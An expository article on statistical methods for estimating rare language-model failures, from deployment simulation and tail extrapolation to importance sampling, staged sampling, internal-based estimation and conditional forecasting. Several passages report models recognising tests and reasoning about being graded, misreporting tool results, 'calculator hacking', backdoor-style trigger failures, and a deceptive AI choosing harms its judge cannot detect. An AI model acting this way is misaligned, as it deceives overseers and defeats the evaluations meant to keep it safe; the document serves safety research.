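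A program that has run for 10,000 hours without failing has a 99.9% chance of running another ten hours without failing, but only a 50% chance of running another 10,000. Any stronger claim needs other evidence, such as how the engineers designed the program or how similar programs have performed. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such evidence could be enough to support a claimed failure rate as low as $10^{-9}$ per hour.

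A chatbot developer has the advantage that thousands of copies of a model can answer test questions at once, so 30 million tests are expensive but possible. Finding 30 million realistic queries and grading the answers accurately is harder.

### Simulating a deployment

One source of realistic queries is past use. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, study *deployment simulation*, which tests a new model by having it answer conversations sampled from real use of an earlier one. The method has five steps:

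1. Sample user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep everything in the conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the grading instructions, and count how often each kind occurs. These rates are the forecast.
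5. After release, apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model and compare.

The sampled conversations include long ones, an advantage over single-question tests. But the old model wrote all the earlier replies, so the method can't fully capture how a conversation with the new model would develop over many turns. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

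The team used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5-series models, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, such as unsafe help with self-harm, fabricated facts and false claims to have finished a task. The sample left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and people who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, so the rates don't describe all use of ChatGPT.

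They compared the forecasts with an existing OpenAI evaluation made up of real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. The comparison covered nine categories of prohibited content over three releases, for 27 cases in total. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, deployment simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 (92%), and the older evaluation in 7 (54%). Across all 27 cases, the results were closer, with 20 and 16 correct predictions.

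Three of the older evaluation's six misses in the 13 cases concerned extremist content. No model failed on its prompts in that category, so the evaluation couldn't predict any change. In real use, the failure rate rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

Deployment simulation did not beat the much simpler forecast that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The team registered this comparison for GPT-5.4 in advance. Simulation gave the better forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better ($p = 0.66$). It beat the simple forecast in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the other 9. So the method seems most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one, which is also when a developer most needs a warning. But this interpretation comes from splitting the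 results after a null finding, so it needs testing on further releases.

The table gives some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Previous model, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Reinforcing delusions, mania or paranoia | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Encouraging harmful emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
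| Misreporting or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for tool results clearly succeeded, predicting a threefold rise. The worst error was for *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. Its real rate was 21 times the forecast, whereas assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of only about three. Williams and colleagues say that errors of this size limit how far the method can be relied on in its current form. They attribute the errors mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments, and estimate that the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5 if the environments had matched perfectly.

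Even the lowest rates in the table matter at scale. A rate of 3.7 per 100,000 means 37,000 unsafe replies about self-harm or suicide in a billion, if the automatic grader is right and the sample is typical. The forecasts are numbers, so a developer could also publish them before release for others to check.

The search for new kinds of misbehaviour is less sensitive than the counts of known kinds. In about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4, the team found no new kind. They assumed that their search would catch any kind that appeared at least ten times, and allowed for up to ten new kinds at once. Under those assumptions, the result rules out any new kind that occurs in more than about 2.9 of every 100,000 conversations. That limit is nearly seven times the rule-of-three bound for a sample of this size. A new kind could still occur more than 28,000 times in a billion conversations without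 exceeding it.

### When a model recognises a test

A clean test result is weak evidence about real use if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. To find out how recognisable tests are, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether records of its own behaviour came from a test or from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the records from each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. It seemed to recognise many of the tests from obvious signs such as exam-style questions.

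A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, so the team also examined the model's written reasoning. In tests designed to look for scheming or cheating, the model reasoned about how people were overseeing or grading it in 62–76% of samples, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. It explicitly reasoned that it was in a test of its alignment in 1.2–26.8% of samples from those tests, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. In deployment simulation, all three measures were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real use.

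This is a strong reason to prefer real conversations for estimating how often a model misbehaves. But the measures depend on what the model writes in its reasoning, and two of the three would miss a model that noticed it was being tested but didn't write that down.

Simulation is harder when a model uses tools, because the tools' results depend on files and websites that may have changed since the original conversation. The team had another model imitate the tools in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. When that model had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, and records of past tool results, a GPT-5.4 judge mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without this access, the rate was 11.6%.

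Outside researchers rarely have access to private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried forecasting from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts are accurate enough to distinguish common misbehaviour from rare misbehaviour, but not to compare two models with similar rates.

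None of these samples is large enough to reliably detect a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, an example Williams and colleagues use to make the same point about their own method. They suggest sampling more heavily from conversations where misbehaviour is likely and correcting for the bias. Other researchers extrapolate from failures common enough to observe. Even these approaches could miss a danger that arises only from a new model's new abilities, because people may never have asked the old model for anything that would reveal it.

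## Can failures too rare to observe be estimated?

Ruling out a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations takes about 30 million tests with no failures, but Williams and colleagues' deployment simulations used only 1.3 million conversations. Several methods are meant to need far fewer tests. Researchers can measure how close a model came to failing and extrapolate, sample from an altered model that fails more often and correct for the alteration, or approach the failure through a series of milder events. More ambitiously, researchers are also trying to calculate the risk from the model's internal workings. Some of these methods do well in experiments, but they all work poorly for a failure that has nothing in common with what the researchers sampled.

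### Extrapolating from near misses

An ordinary test records only whether the system failed. A question with a 5% chance of drawing a dangerous answer will usually pass, just like one with a one-in-a-billion chance. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses the difference between these probabilities. It defines a query's *elicitation probability* as the chance that one sampled answer to it shows a specified behaviour. If the drug assistant recommends ten times the right dose in one of every 10,000 answers to some question, that question's elicitation probability is 0.0001.

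A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying these gives the probability of any particular sentence, including one the model has never produced. So a test with no failures at all can still yield a list of elicitation probabilities, and the method extrapolates from the highest of them:

1. Draw a sample of queries and find the elicitation probability $p$ of each.
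2. Convert each one to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, using natural logarithms. The score rises with $p$. It is −2.6 for a probability of one in a million, −1.5 for 1%, 0.4 for 50% and 4.6 for 99%.
3. For each of the ten highest scores, estimate $S(\psi)$, the share of all queries that would score higher.
4. Fit a straight line to these ten points, $\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$.
5. Extend the line to scores too rare to appear in the sample.

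Let $Q(n)$ be the score that one query in $n$ exceeds, which is roughly the score of the worst query among $n$. By definition $S(Q(n)) = 1/n$, so the line gives

$$-\log n = a\,Q(n) + b \quad\Rightarrow\quad Q(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}$$

Jones and colleagues print the last step with the sign of $b$ reversed, apparently by mistake. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) give the version above in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*.

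Suppose the fitted line has $a = -3$ and $b = -10$. For a thousand queries, $\log n$ is 6.9, so $Q$ is −1.03. Converting with $p = e^{-e^{-Q}}$ gives a $p$ of about 6%.

| Queries | Forecast elicitation probability of the worst one |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% |
| 10,000 | 27% |
| 100,000 | 55% |
| 1 million | 76% |

A developer who sampled one answer to each of a thousand queries would probably see no failures. But among a million queries, the developer should expect one that has about a 75% chance of producing the failure each time it is asked.

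The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics hydrologists use to estimate the height of a hundred-year flood. Under fairly general conditions, the highest value in a large sample follows one of three kinds of distribution. If it follows the *Gumbel* distribution, $\log S$ becomes a straight line in the tail. Jones and colleagues give only a loose argument for why this distribution should apply to elicitation scores, so the main evidence for the method is how well it forecasts.

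To test the method, researchers had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical or biological substances. They calculated the probability that several older Claude models would answer each query with one specific harmful sentence. They then used small sets of queries to forecast the highest probability for any query in much larger sets. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they make a system look safer than it is.

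However, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000.

Counting only one exact sentence as a failure is also narrow. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues checked whether whole answers sampled from Claude 3.5 Haiku contained a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the keyword's probability on the worst query would exceed 50%. The method also worked on queries that weren't trying to cause harm. The team gave a model up to 90,000 sets of standing instructions, such as acting as a health assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions where one option was to seek power or avoid being shut down. Forecasts of the highest probability of choosing that option were off by 0.05 on average, compared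 with 0.12 for the bell-curve method.

Sometimes the danger isn't concentrated in the worst query. The chance of at least one failure when each of $n$ queries gets one answer is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i)$$

If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of eliciting a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Forecasts of this combined risk, made from 1,000 queries, were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

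None of the experiments extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude, because checking a forecast requires running the larger set of tests. Going from a thousand tests to a billion conversations would mean extrapolating by six. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to hold that far, but they have no data on whether it does.

### Sampling from an unsafe version of the model

A dangerous answer can take many forms, so the probability of any one wording can greatly understate a query's risk. An alternative is to sample many answers and count the harmful ones. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) did this in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, using 313 plainly harmful requests and five small, freely downloadable models whose developers had trained them to refuse such requests. The table gives the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer.

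| Model | One answer, always choosing the likeliest token | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A standard test with one answer per request would have made four of these models look almost perfectly safe. But generating 10,000 answers per request takes too much compute for routine use, and it can't measure a probability far below one in 10,000.

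*Importance sampling* requires fewer answers because it draws them from a different model that fails more often, then corrects for the difference between the two models. Angell and colleagues create an unsafe version of the original model by *activation steering*. They record the numbers that the model computes internally while processing safe and unsafe examples, and take the average difference between the two sets. Adding a multiple of that difference to the model's internal numbers while it writes makes harmful answers more likely.

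Suppose the drug assistant has one possible dangerous answer to a question and gives it with a probability of 1 in 10,000. A sample of 500 answers would miss it 95% of the time. The steered version gives the same answer half the time, which is 5,000 times as often, so each appearance should count as 1/5,000 of a failure. About 250 of 500 answers from the steered version are dangerous. They count as 250/5,000 = 0.05 failures, and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the true probability.

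In general, if the original model gives answer $x$ with probability $p(x)$, the unsafe version gives it with probability $q(x)$, and $h(x)$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, then

$$\Pr(\text{harm}) = \sum_x p(x)\,h(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,h(x)$$

The right-hand side is an average over answers from the unsafe version, each weighted by $p(x)/q(x)$. The $q(x)$ cancels, so the estimate is correct on average for any unsafe version that can produce every harmful answer the original can. The choice of unsafe version strongly affects how much the estimate varies around that average.

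Angell and colleagues matched the results of sampling 10,000 answers using 10 to 20 times fewer. For example, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. The method also worked for invented facts and flattery, and it saved the most samples where the behaviour was rarest. It requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on a model that a company offers only as a service. The experiments covered single questions to models that don't reason at length before answering.

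The estimate can be badly wrong if the unsafe version fails in different ways from the original. Suppose the assistant also gives a second dangerous answer with probability 3 in 10,000, and steering has reduced that probability to 1 in 100,000. The true risk is then 4 in 10,000. But 99.5% of samples of 500 will not contain the second answer, and their estimates will be about 1 in 10,000. In the other 0.5%, the second answer appears with a weight of 30, and the estimate rises to about 6%. The average over many repetitions still equals the true risk, but a developer who runs the test once will almost certainly get an estimate of about a quarter of it. The sample will contain plenty of dangerous answers and give no sign that anything is missing.

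Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem *under-coverage*. Their method creates the unsafe version by adjusting the model's weights in steps, moving towards the failure but back towards the original when a few answers start to dominate the estimate. It needs no examples of the failure to start. In the setting where the true probabilities were easiest to verify, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling for events rarer than one in 10 million, even when the adjustments are counted. The rarest events had a probability of about one in a billion.

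These are the most impressive figures for very rare events, but the models were small (at most 2.6 billion parameters) and the team chose events whose probabilities it could check, such as the presence of particular tokens. For events with probabilities below one in 10 million on the smaller model, 95% of the estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability, which is accurate enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion.

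*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach, which samples only from the original model instead of creating an unsafe one. It periodically shifts effort towards half-written answers that seem to be heading for a failure, using the model's internal signals to identify them.

### Approaching a failure in stages

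Importance sampling holds the question fixed and looks for rare answers. To estimate how often rare *questions* cause trouble, researchers can break a small probability into larger ones. If $F_1, F_2, \dots, F_m$ are increasingly severe events, each included in the one before, then

$$\Pr(F_m) = \Pr(F_1) \times \Pr(F_2 \mid F_1) \times \dots \times \Pr(F_m \mid F_{m-1})$$

Six factors of one in ten make one in a million, and a few hundred tests can measure one in ten fairly well. Engineers have long used this technique, called *subset simulation*, to estimate how likely structures are to fail, as *SCARCE* (2026) notes. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, apply it to chatbots in a system called RareTrap:

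1. Draw 1,000 random prompts and score how severe each answer is.
2. Set a threshold that the most severe tenth of the answers reach, and keep the prompts that produced them.
3. Make small random changes to those prompts, rejecting any change that takes the answer back below the threshold, until there are 1,000 again. The rules for making changes ensure that the new prompts are a fair sample of all prompts above the threshold.
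4. Set a higher threshold in the same way, and continue until the target is within reach.
5. Multiply the shares together.

The method needs only a model's answers, so it also works on commercial systems. Eshra and colleagues tested ten freely downloadable models for two behaviours that waste computing power: answers of at least 20,000 tokens and answers that repeat themselves almost endlessly. They tested two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, only for length.

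For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a high reasoning setting, a tenth of the prompts drew answers of at least 878 tokens. A tenth of those prompts reached 1,719, a tenth of those reached 8,118, and 33.5% of the final group reached 20,000. The estimated probability of reaching 20,000 tokens is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about one in 3,000. For GPT-5.4 on its highest reasoning setting, the estimate was 1.3%. In nearly all of its longest responses, hidden reasoning used up the whole token allowance, so the user would have received no text.

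The Claude estimate took 3,700 evaluations. The same number of random prompts would have produced about one 20,000-token answer, enough to notice the problem but not to measure it. Many of the other failures weren't rare. In 16 of the 40 tests of downloadable models, 200 random prompts were enough, and Phi-4-reasoning reached 20,000 tokens on every prompt.

These high rates depend heavily on the prompts. To get a precisely defined distribution, RareTrap draws 200 random numbers and converts them into 40 tokens using a language model's numerical representations of tokens. The resulting prompts are random strings, not questions that people asked. Using a different model's representations changes the prompts and therefore the estimates. The table gives the estimated chance of an answer of at least 20,000 tokens.

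| Model tested | Prompts built from its own tokens | Prompts built from Qwen3-0.6B's tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 54.5% | 0.93% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 30.5% | 1.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 1.9% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.33% | 0.39% |

On its own tokens, Nemotron looks far worse than Mistral, but on Qwen's tokens it looks far better. Eshra and colleagues say to treat such figures as controlled comparisons, "not as estimates of deployment prevalence". The main figure also doesn't show the effect of a safety filter that blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Anthropic's model.

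In four cases where the team also sampled directly, the average of five RareTrap runs agreed with the direct estimate. The team makes no claim about accuracy at much lower probabilities.

Working in stages requires a measure of severity that rises as an output gets closer to the failure. Answer length is ideal, since an answer must reach 2,000 tokens before it reaches 20,000. But as Yang and colleagues point out, many important failures are all or nothing, such as an AI system deleting important data, and a yes-or-no score doesn't indicate which outputs are closer to failure. They also tested the approach of *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), which uses a score to guide small changes to a model's output. That approach found no examples of events with probabilities below about one in 100,000, probably because small changes rarely lead from ordinary outputs to an isolated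 group of bad ones.

### Estimating risk from a model's internals

The methods described so far all run the model many times. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* instead proposes estimating the probability of a catastrophe from the network's structure, without having to find an input that causes one. The paper is from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group that works on the theory of AI alignment.

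The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, from 2025, gives a simple example. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold at once, and someone who understands the network knows the conditions are independent. If each has a probability of one in a million, the probability of a catastrophe is $10^{-18}$. Measuring the three conditions separately takes about three million samples, while observing one catastrophe would take about $10^{18}$. The estimate is wrong if the conditions are not independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher.

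Real networks rarely have such a simple structure, and ARC expects the full explanation of one to be too complicated for a person to follow. It therefore wants an algorithm that can use the explanation. One early version starts with a distribution of inputs, such as a bell curve, and approximates how the numbers inside the network are distributed after each layer. It then uses the distribution at the last layer to estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

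ARC itself considers this version flawed because it doesn't keep track of how the network computed each number. For example, a network might calculate the same complicated yes-or-no function of its input twice and output 1 if the two results match. The output is always 1, but the layer-by-layer method treats the results as independent coin flips and estimates a 50% chance of a 1. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which combines a model's internal activations with nested events, reports a related problem. Its method can treat activations as independent when they are only uncorrelated, which mainly leads to overestimates for rare events.

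In early experiments by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), estimates from a model's internals beat naive sampling but not importance sampling, according to the talk *Low probability estimation*. ARC then turned to simpler networks. In May 2026, its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* announced an algorithm that estimates a network's average output from its weights, without running the network. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the algorithm sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. It did even better on rare events. Sampling $N$ inputs reveals almost nothing about probabilities well below $1/N$, but with similar computation the algorithm was sometimes within 30% of the truth at probabilities 100 times lower than $1/N$.

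These networks were untrained, with random weights. Training creates the kind of structure that the algorithm's approximations leave out, and ARC says the method will have no practical use until it can handle trained networks. The work advances the mathematics, but it doesn't yet provide an estimate for any deployed system.

ARC argues that even rough estimates could help with its main concern, an AI that behaves well in training while intending to cause harm later. Such a system would cause catastrophes far more often than one that could only do so by accident, so we could tell them apart even with an estimate that was wrong by a large factor.

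### The queries and the judge

An estimate of how often a failure occurs applies only to the queries it assumes. Jones and colleagues assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, but Angell and colleagues show how much a small departure from that can matter. They had another model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to make it more likely to get a harmful answer. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in a million, but for the most effective rewording it was 19%. The lower figure is too low for their direct sampling to verify, but shifts this large appeared across many requests.

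They then used 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, and the predictions were good. This was an easy version of the task, though, because a random split puts rewordings of nearly every request in both groups. Schwarzer and Niekum tested a harder one, in which models had to keep a password secret. When they forecast from only the mildest extraction attempts and tested on the other kinds, the squared error rose from 3.1 to 13.8.

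The methods also depend on the judge that decides whether an answer is a failure, which is usually another AI model. They estimate how often the judge *reports* a failure, so false alarms can outnumber very rare real failures, just as in ordinary testing. If the judge misses a kind of harm completely, the estimate for that kind will be zero. Angell and colleagues used the same judge for their quick estimates and for the 10,000-answer samples they checked them against, so the close agreement between the two doesn't show how often the judge was wrong. Eshra and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing behaviours that a computer can count, but bad medical advice can't be counted that way. ARC adds that a capable AI might be able to predict which harmful actions its judge can't recognise, and choose those.

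### When the tail doesn't follow a straight line

Extrapolation also requires the tail to follow the same trend beyond the observed data. In the worked example, the worst of a thousand queries had a probability of 6%. With that point fixed, changing the slope from −3 to −4 lowers the forecast for a million queries from 76% to 61%, and a slope of −2 raises the forecast to 92%. Slope errors of that size are unsurprising when there are only ten points to fit.

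Schwarzer and Niekum separate this kind of noise from errors caused by the shape of the tail. The noise usually makes forecasts a little too high, which may help explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were more often too high than too low. But if the tail curves so that scores rise faster than the line, the forecast will be too low. This happened for each of eleven models on real prompts that the WildChat collection marks as toxic, where the forecast underestimated the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. Developers therefore can't assume that forecasts will tend to be too high elsewhere, as they did in Jones and colleagues' experiments.

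Schwarzer and Niekum change the model to make its failures easier to forecast, though a better forecasting method might also help. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small group and a large one, use the small group to forecast the highest scores in the large one, and adjust the model to reduce the error. This can be dangerous without safeguards, because the adjustments can make failures more predictable by making them more likely. In one run without safeguards, the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. Their main method therefore blocks adjustments that would raise a prompt's risk.

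In the password game, this training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, making a typical error about eight times smaller. Training the model only to leak less cut it by a factor of less than six. Both kinds of training made the worst leak far less likely. In a maze game with rare traps, the new method did about as well as ordinary training, and better once the team added a statistical correction to both. In earlier runs on the toxic prompts, a stronger version of the method ruined the models' replies. A gentler version that barely changed the model cut the squared error on those prompts by a factor of 3.2.

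A model trained against a risk score might learn to lower the score without becoming safer, for instance by leaking the password later in its reply. The team checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from a 4-billion-parameter model. Before training, 388 leaked the password, and after training none did. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, and they tested it only on the kinds of prompt it had trained on.

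### Failures with their own trigger

Suppose the drug assistant gives lethal advice whenever a question contains a certain odd string of characters, which appears in one question in a million. A test of 10,000 questions has a 99% chance of containing no such question, but the 12 million questions the assistant receives in a year would contain about 12.

None of the 10,000 test questions contains the string, so a line could fit their results perfectly and still give no sign of the danger. Schwarzer and Niekum created this situation in the password game. Prompts that an algorithm had optimised to extract the password made up 0.32% of the total, so a test set of 44 prompts had about an 87% chance of containing none. They point out that when a model's results on common and rare inputs are largely unrelated, no forecasting method can predict the rare results from the common ones alone. Training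 for predictable tails worked in the game because the training sets included the optimised prompts, so it offers little protection against a trigger that nobody knows about.

Importance sampling would correctly find that each test question is safe, since none contains the trigger string. Simulation in stages might find the trigger if questions that partly match it drew slightly worse answers. But if the trigger works like a password, a string with one wrong character has no effect, so the search can't detect that it is close. Betley and colleagues' model, which misbehaved only when a trigger phrase was present, suggests that fine-tuning can create such failures.

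Reading the model's internals seems the most promising approach, because whatever responds to the trigger must be somewhere in the weights. But ARC describes a case where this approach would fail, at least in the form ARC first proposed. A deceptive AI might wait for an input that it expects to receive one day but that its testers cannot produce, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle. An estimate based on the testers' inputs would assign that input almost no probability. ARC hopes to incorporate the AI's information about its future inputs into the estimate, but it does not yet have a working method.

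## What happens when the system is used for scenario planning?

Planners ask about rare conditions on purpose. Suppose a health agency limits how many painkiller tablets a shop can sell in one packet, and is considering removing the limit. It asks the drug assistant whether hospital admissions for overdose would rise if it did. The answer is a *conditional forecast*, a prediction of what would happen if some condition held, whether or not it ever does. An ordinary forecast would instead predict whether admissions will rise next year.

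People mostly plan for conditions unlike the present, such as a new policy, a run on a bank or a storm stronger than any on record, so their queries are rare in past data. A developer who took the no-requirement reading could ignore these queries as long as nobody relied on the answers, but not once an agency used the answers to set policy.

### Why a track record does not cover untried options

Policy A keeps the limit, and policy B removes it. Each year the agency asks for the probability that admissions will rise under each policy, then chooses A. It grades the forecasts with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if admissions rise, 0 if they don't). Lower scores are better.

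Two assistants both give a 20% chance of a rise under A. For B, one says 90% and the other says 5%. In a year when admissions rise, both score 0.64, and in any other year both score 0.04. After 50 years they have identical records and still give opposite advice about B. In general, if the agency chooses A in a share $\pi_A$ of years and B in a share $\pi_B$, then

$$\text{expected score} = \pi_A \, \mathbb{E}[(p_A - Y_A)^2] + \pi_B \, \mathbb{E}[(p_B - Y_B)^2]$$

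where $p$ is the forecast for a policy and $Y$ is the outcome under it. This is a weighted sum like the one for headline accuracy, but here the weight on B is zero. A developer who lacks overdose questions can go out and collect some, whereas nobody can collect the results of a policy that nobody has tried.

Trying B occasionally helps little if the agency removes the limit only when overdoses are already falling, because those years provide little evidence about what removing it would do in a bad year. The same problem arises in *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (2026), which uses a language model to estimate what a loan would have returned at a different interest rate. The paper treats good predictions of actual returns as necessary but not sufficient for good estimates. Lenders tend to charge risky borrowers more, so a model could predict defaults well from the interest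 rate and still give poor estimates of what changing the rate would do.

*What if Tomorrow is the World Cup Final?* (2026) notes that researchers have tested forecasts of this kind only on synthetic data or on conditions that occurred. In a simulated world, researchers can also test forecasts about conditions that did not occur, because they can run the world twice. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which rival civilisations build cities and fight. A forecaster reads a report on a game at turn 60 and predicts its state 30 to 210 turns later. To score a conditional forecast, the researchers copy the saved game, change one thing and let the copy play on.

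In one pilot, the change to the game was turning a civilisation into a republic. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, had a Brier score of 0.169 on the ordinary questions and 0.165 when the question contained an "if" clause that changed nothing. With the real change, its score was 0.360, worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Still, for all nine models in the main comparison, forecasts made after being told about the change were closer to the altered game's outcome than forecasts that ignored it. Lee and colleagues describe these pilots as demonstrations, and a game with fixed rules is much simpler than a health system, so 0.360 should not be read as an estimate of how models do on real policy questions. But the result does show that a model can score reasonably well on ordinary questions and very badly on conditional questions about the same world.

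The model also underestimated the risk of bad outcomes in the simulation. For each civilisation, it predicted a level that the treasury would have only a 10% chance of falling below. At the longest horizons, treasuries fell below that level about half the time.

### Decision markets

Economists and computer scientists encountered the scoring problem when they tried to use betting markets to make decisions. In a *prediction market*, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a forecast. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a *decision market*, which has one conditional market for each option. The decision-maker compares the forecasts, picks an option and cancels the bets on the others.

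Othman and Sandholm (2010) studied the obvious rule of picking whichever option has the best forecast. They showed that a scoring rule can motivate a single expert to honestly identify the best option. But in a market with several experts, no scoring rule can guarantee that honest forecasts score best.

*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) gives an example in which a manager will hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The current market estimates are 60% for developer A and 80% for developer B. An expert believes that B's figure is right but A's should be 70%. If she honestly corrects A's figure, the manager still hires B and cancels the bets on A, so her correction earns nothing. She does better by also pushing B's figure below 70%. The manager then hires A and cancels the bets on B, so the expert profits from her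 correction and loses nothing on her lie. The manager ends up with a developer who has a 70% chance of finishing on time instead of 80%.

The remedy is to give every option some chance of being chosen and to weight the scores accordingly. If the decision-maker chooses option $a$ with probability $d_a$, and $s(p_a)$ is an ordinary score that rewards honesty, the expert gets $s(p_a)/d_a$ when the decision-maker chooses $a$. Her expected payment is

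$$\sum_a d_a \times \frac{1}{d_a}\,\mathbb{E}[s(p_a)] = \sum_a \mathbb{E}[s(p_a)]$$

The probabilities cancel, as they do in importance sampling, so she gains nothing by influencing the choice. Chen and colleagues prove that no scheme can do without this randomness. If some option has no chance of being chosen, two experts who disagree only about that option have the same expected payment for any given report, so no payment can make honesty strictly best for both. (The result concerns experts who consider only the payoff from their current forecast.)

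A decision-maker can still choose the best-looking option most of the time. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes rules that approximate "pick the best" by giving high probabilities to the options with good forecasts. But if the agency removes the packet limit with a probability of 1%, it has to multiply the scores for B by 100, and its maximum possible payout rises as that probability shrinks. It would also need about 300 decisions to have a 95% chance of trying B even once. For many conditions that planners care about, such as a war or a banking collapse, nobody would accept even a 1% chance of causing them for the sake of better forecasts.

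If developers train an AI forecaster on the outcomes of decisions that follow its advice, training could favour forecasts that steer people towards options where it scores well. Even without that incentive, the forecaster would get no feedback on options that people never choose. The Predictor that Bengio and colleagues propose would face a version of this problem, because its safety checks rely on estimates of the harm that would follow from answers it may then withhold.

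### AI weather models and record-breaking extremes

Weather provides better evidence than policy does because extreme weather eventually happens, and researchers can then compare it with the forecasts. Researchers can also leave past extremes out of a model's training data and test whether it can predict them.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, did the second. A *gray swan* is an event that is physically possible but absent from the historical record. They worked with FourCastNet, an AI model that learns from past weather how the atmosphere changes over six hours, and can then forecast days ahead by repeating the step. They trained it on data from 1979 to 2015 with different parts removed:

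- Some versions saw everything.
- Some saw no tropical cyclones of Category 3 or above, which meant removing 25% of the data.
- Some lost the same amount of data at random but kept all the strong cyclones.
- Some lost the strong cyclones from one ocean region only, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic.

Training with five random seeds on each of the five training sets produced 25 models. The test set was 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. Models trained on strong cyclones forecast the storms' development fairly well but somewhat underestimated their strength. Models trained without strong cyclones predicted storms barely stronger than the strongest in their training data. When a forecast started from a storm already above that strength, these models predicted that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, all their forecasts missed the Category 5 peak and predicted a storm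 closer to Category 3.

The models trained with and without strong cyclones scored about the same on global weather, tropical weather and weaker cyclones. Their forecasts of the storms' paths were also about the same. A buyer comparing these figures would have had no reason to expect one model to miss the most destructive storms.

The models whose training data lacked strong cyclones from only one region did much better. They predicted that storms in that region would intensify, often into Category 5, presumably because they had learned from similar storms elsewhere. Training on strong storms outside the tropics did not help, even though their central pressures are just as low, because a different physical process drives them. Whether a condition is new to a model therefore depends on whether its training data include events driven by the same physical process, which a planner may find hard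 to judge.

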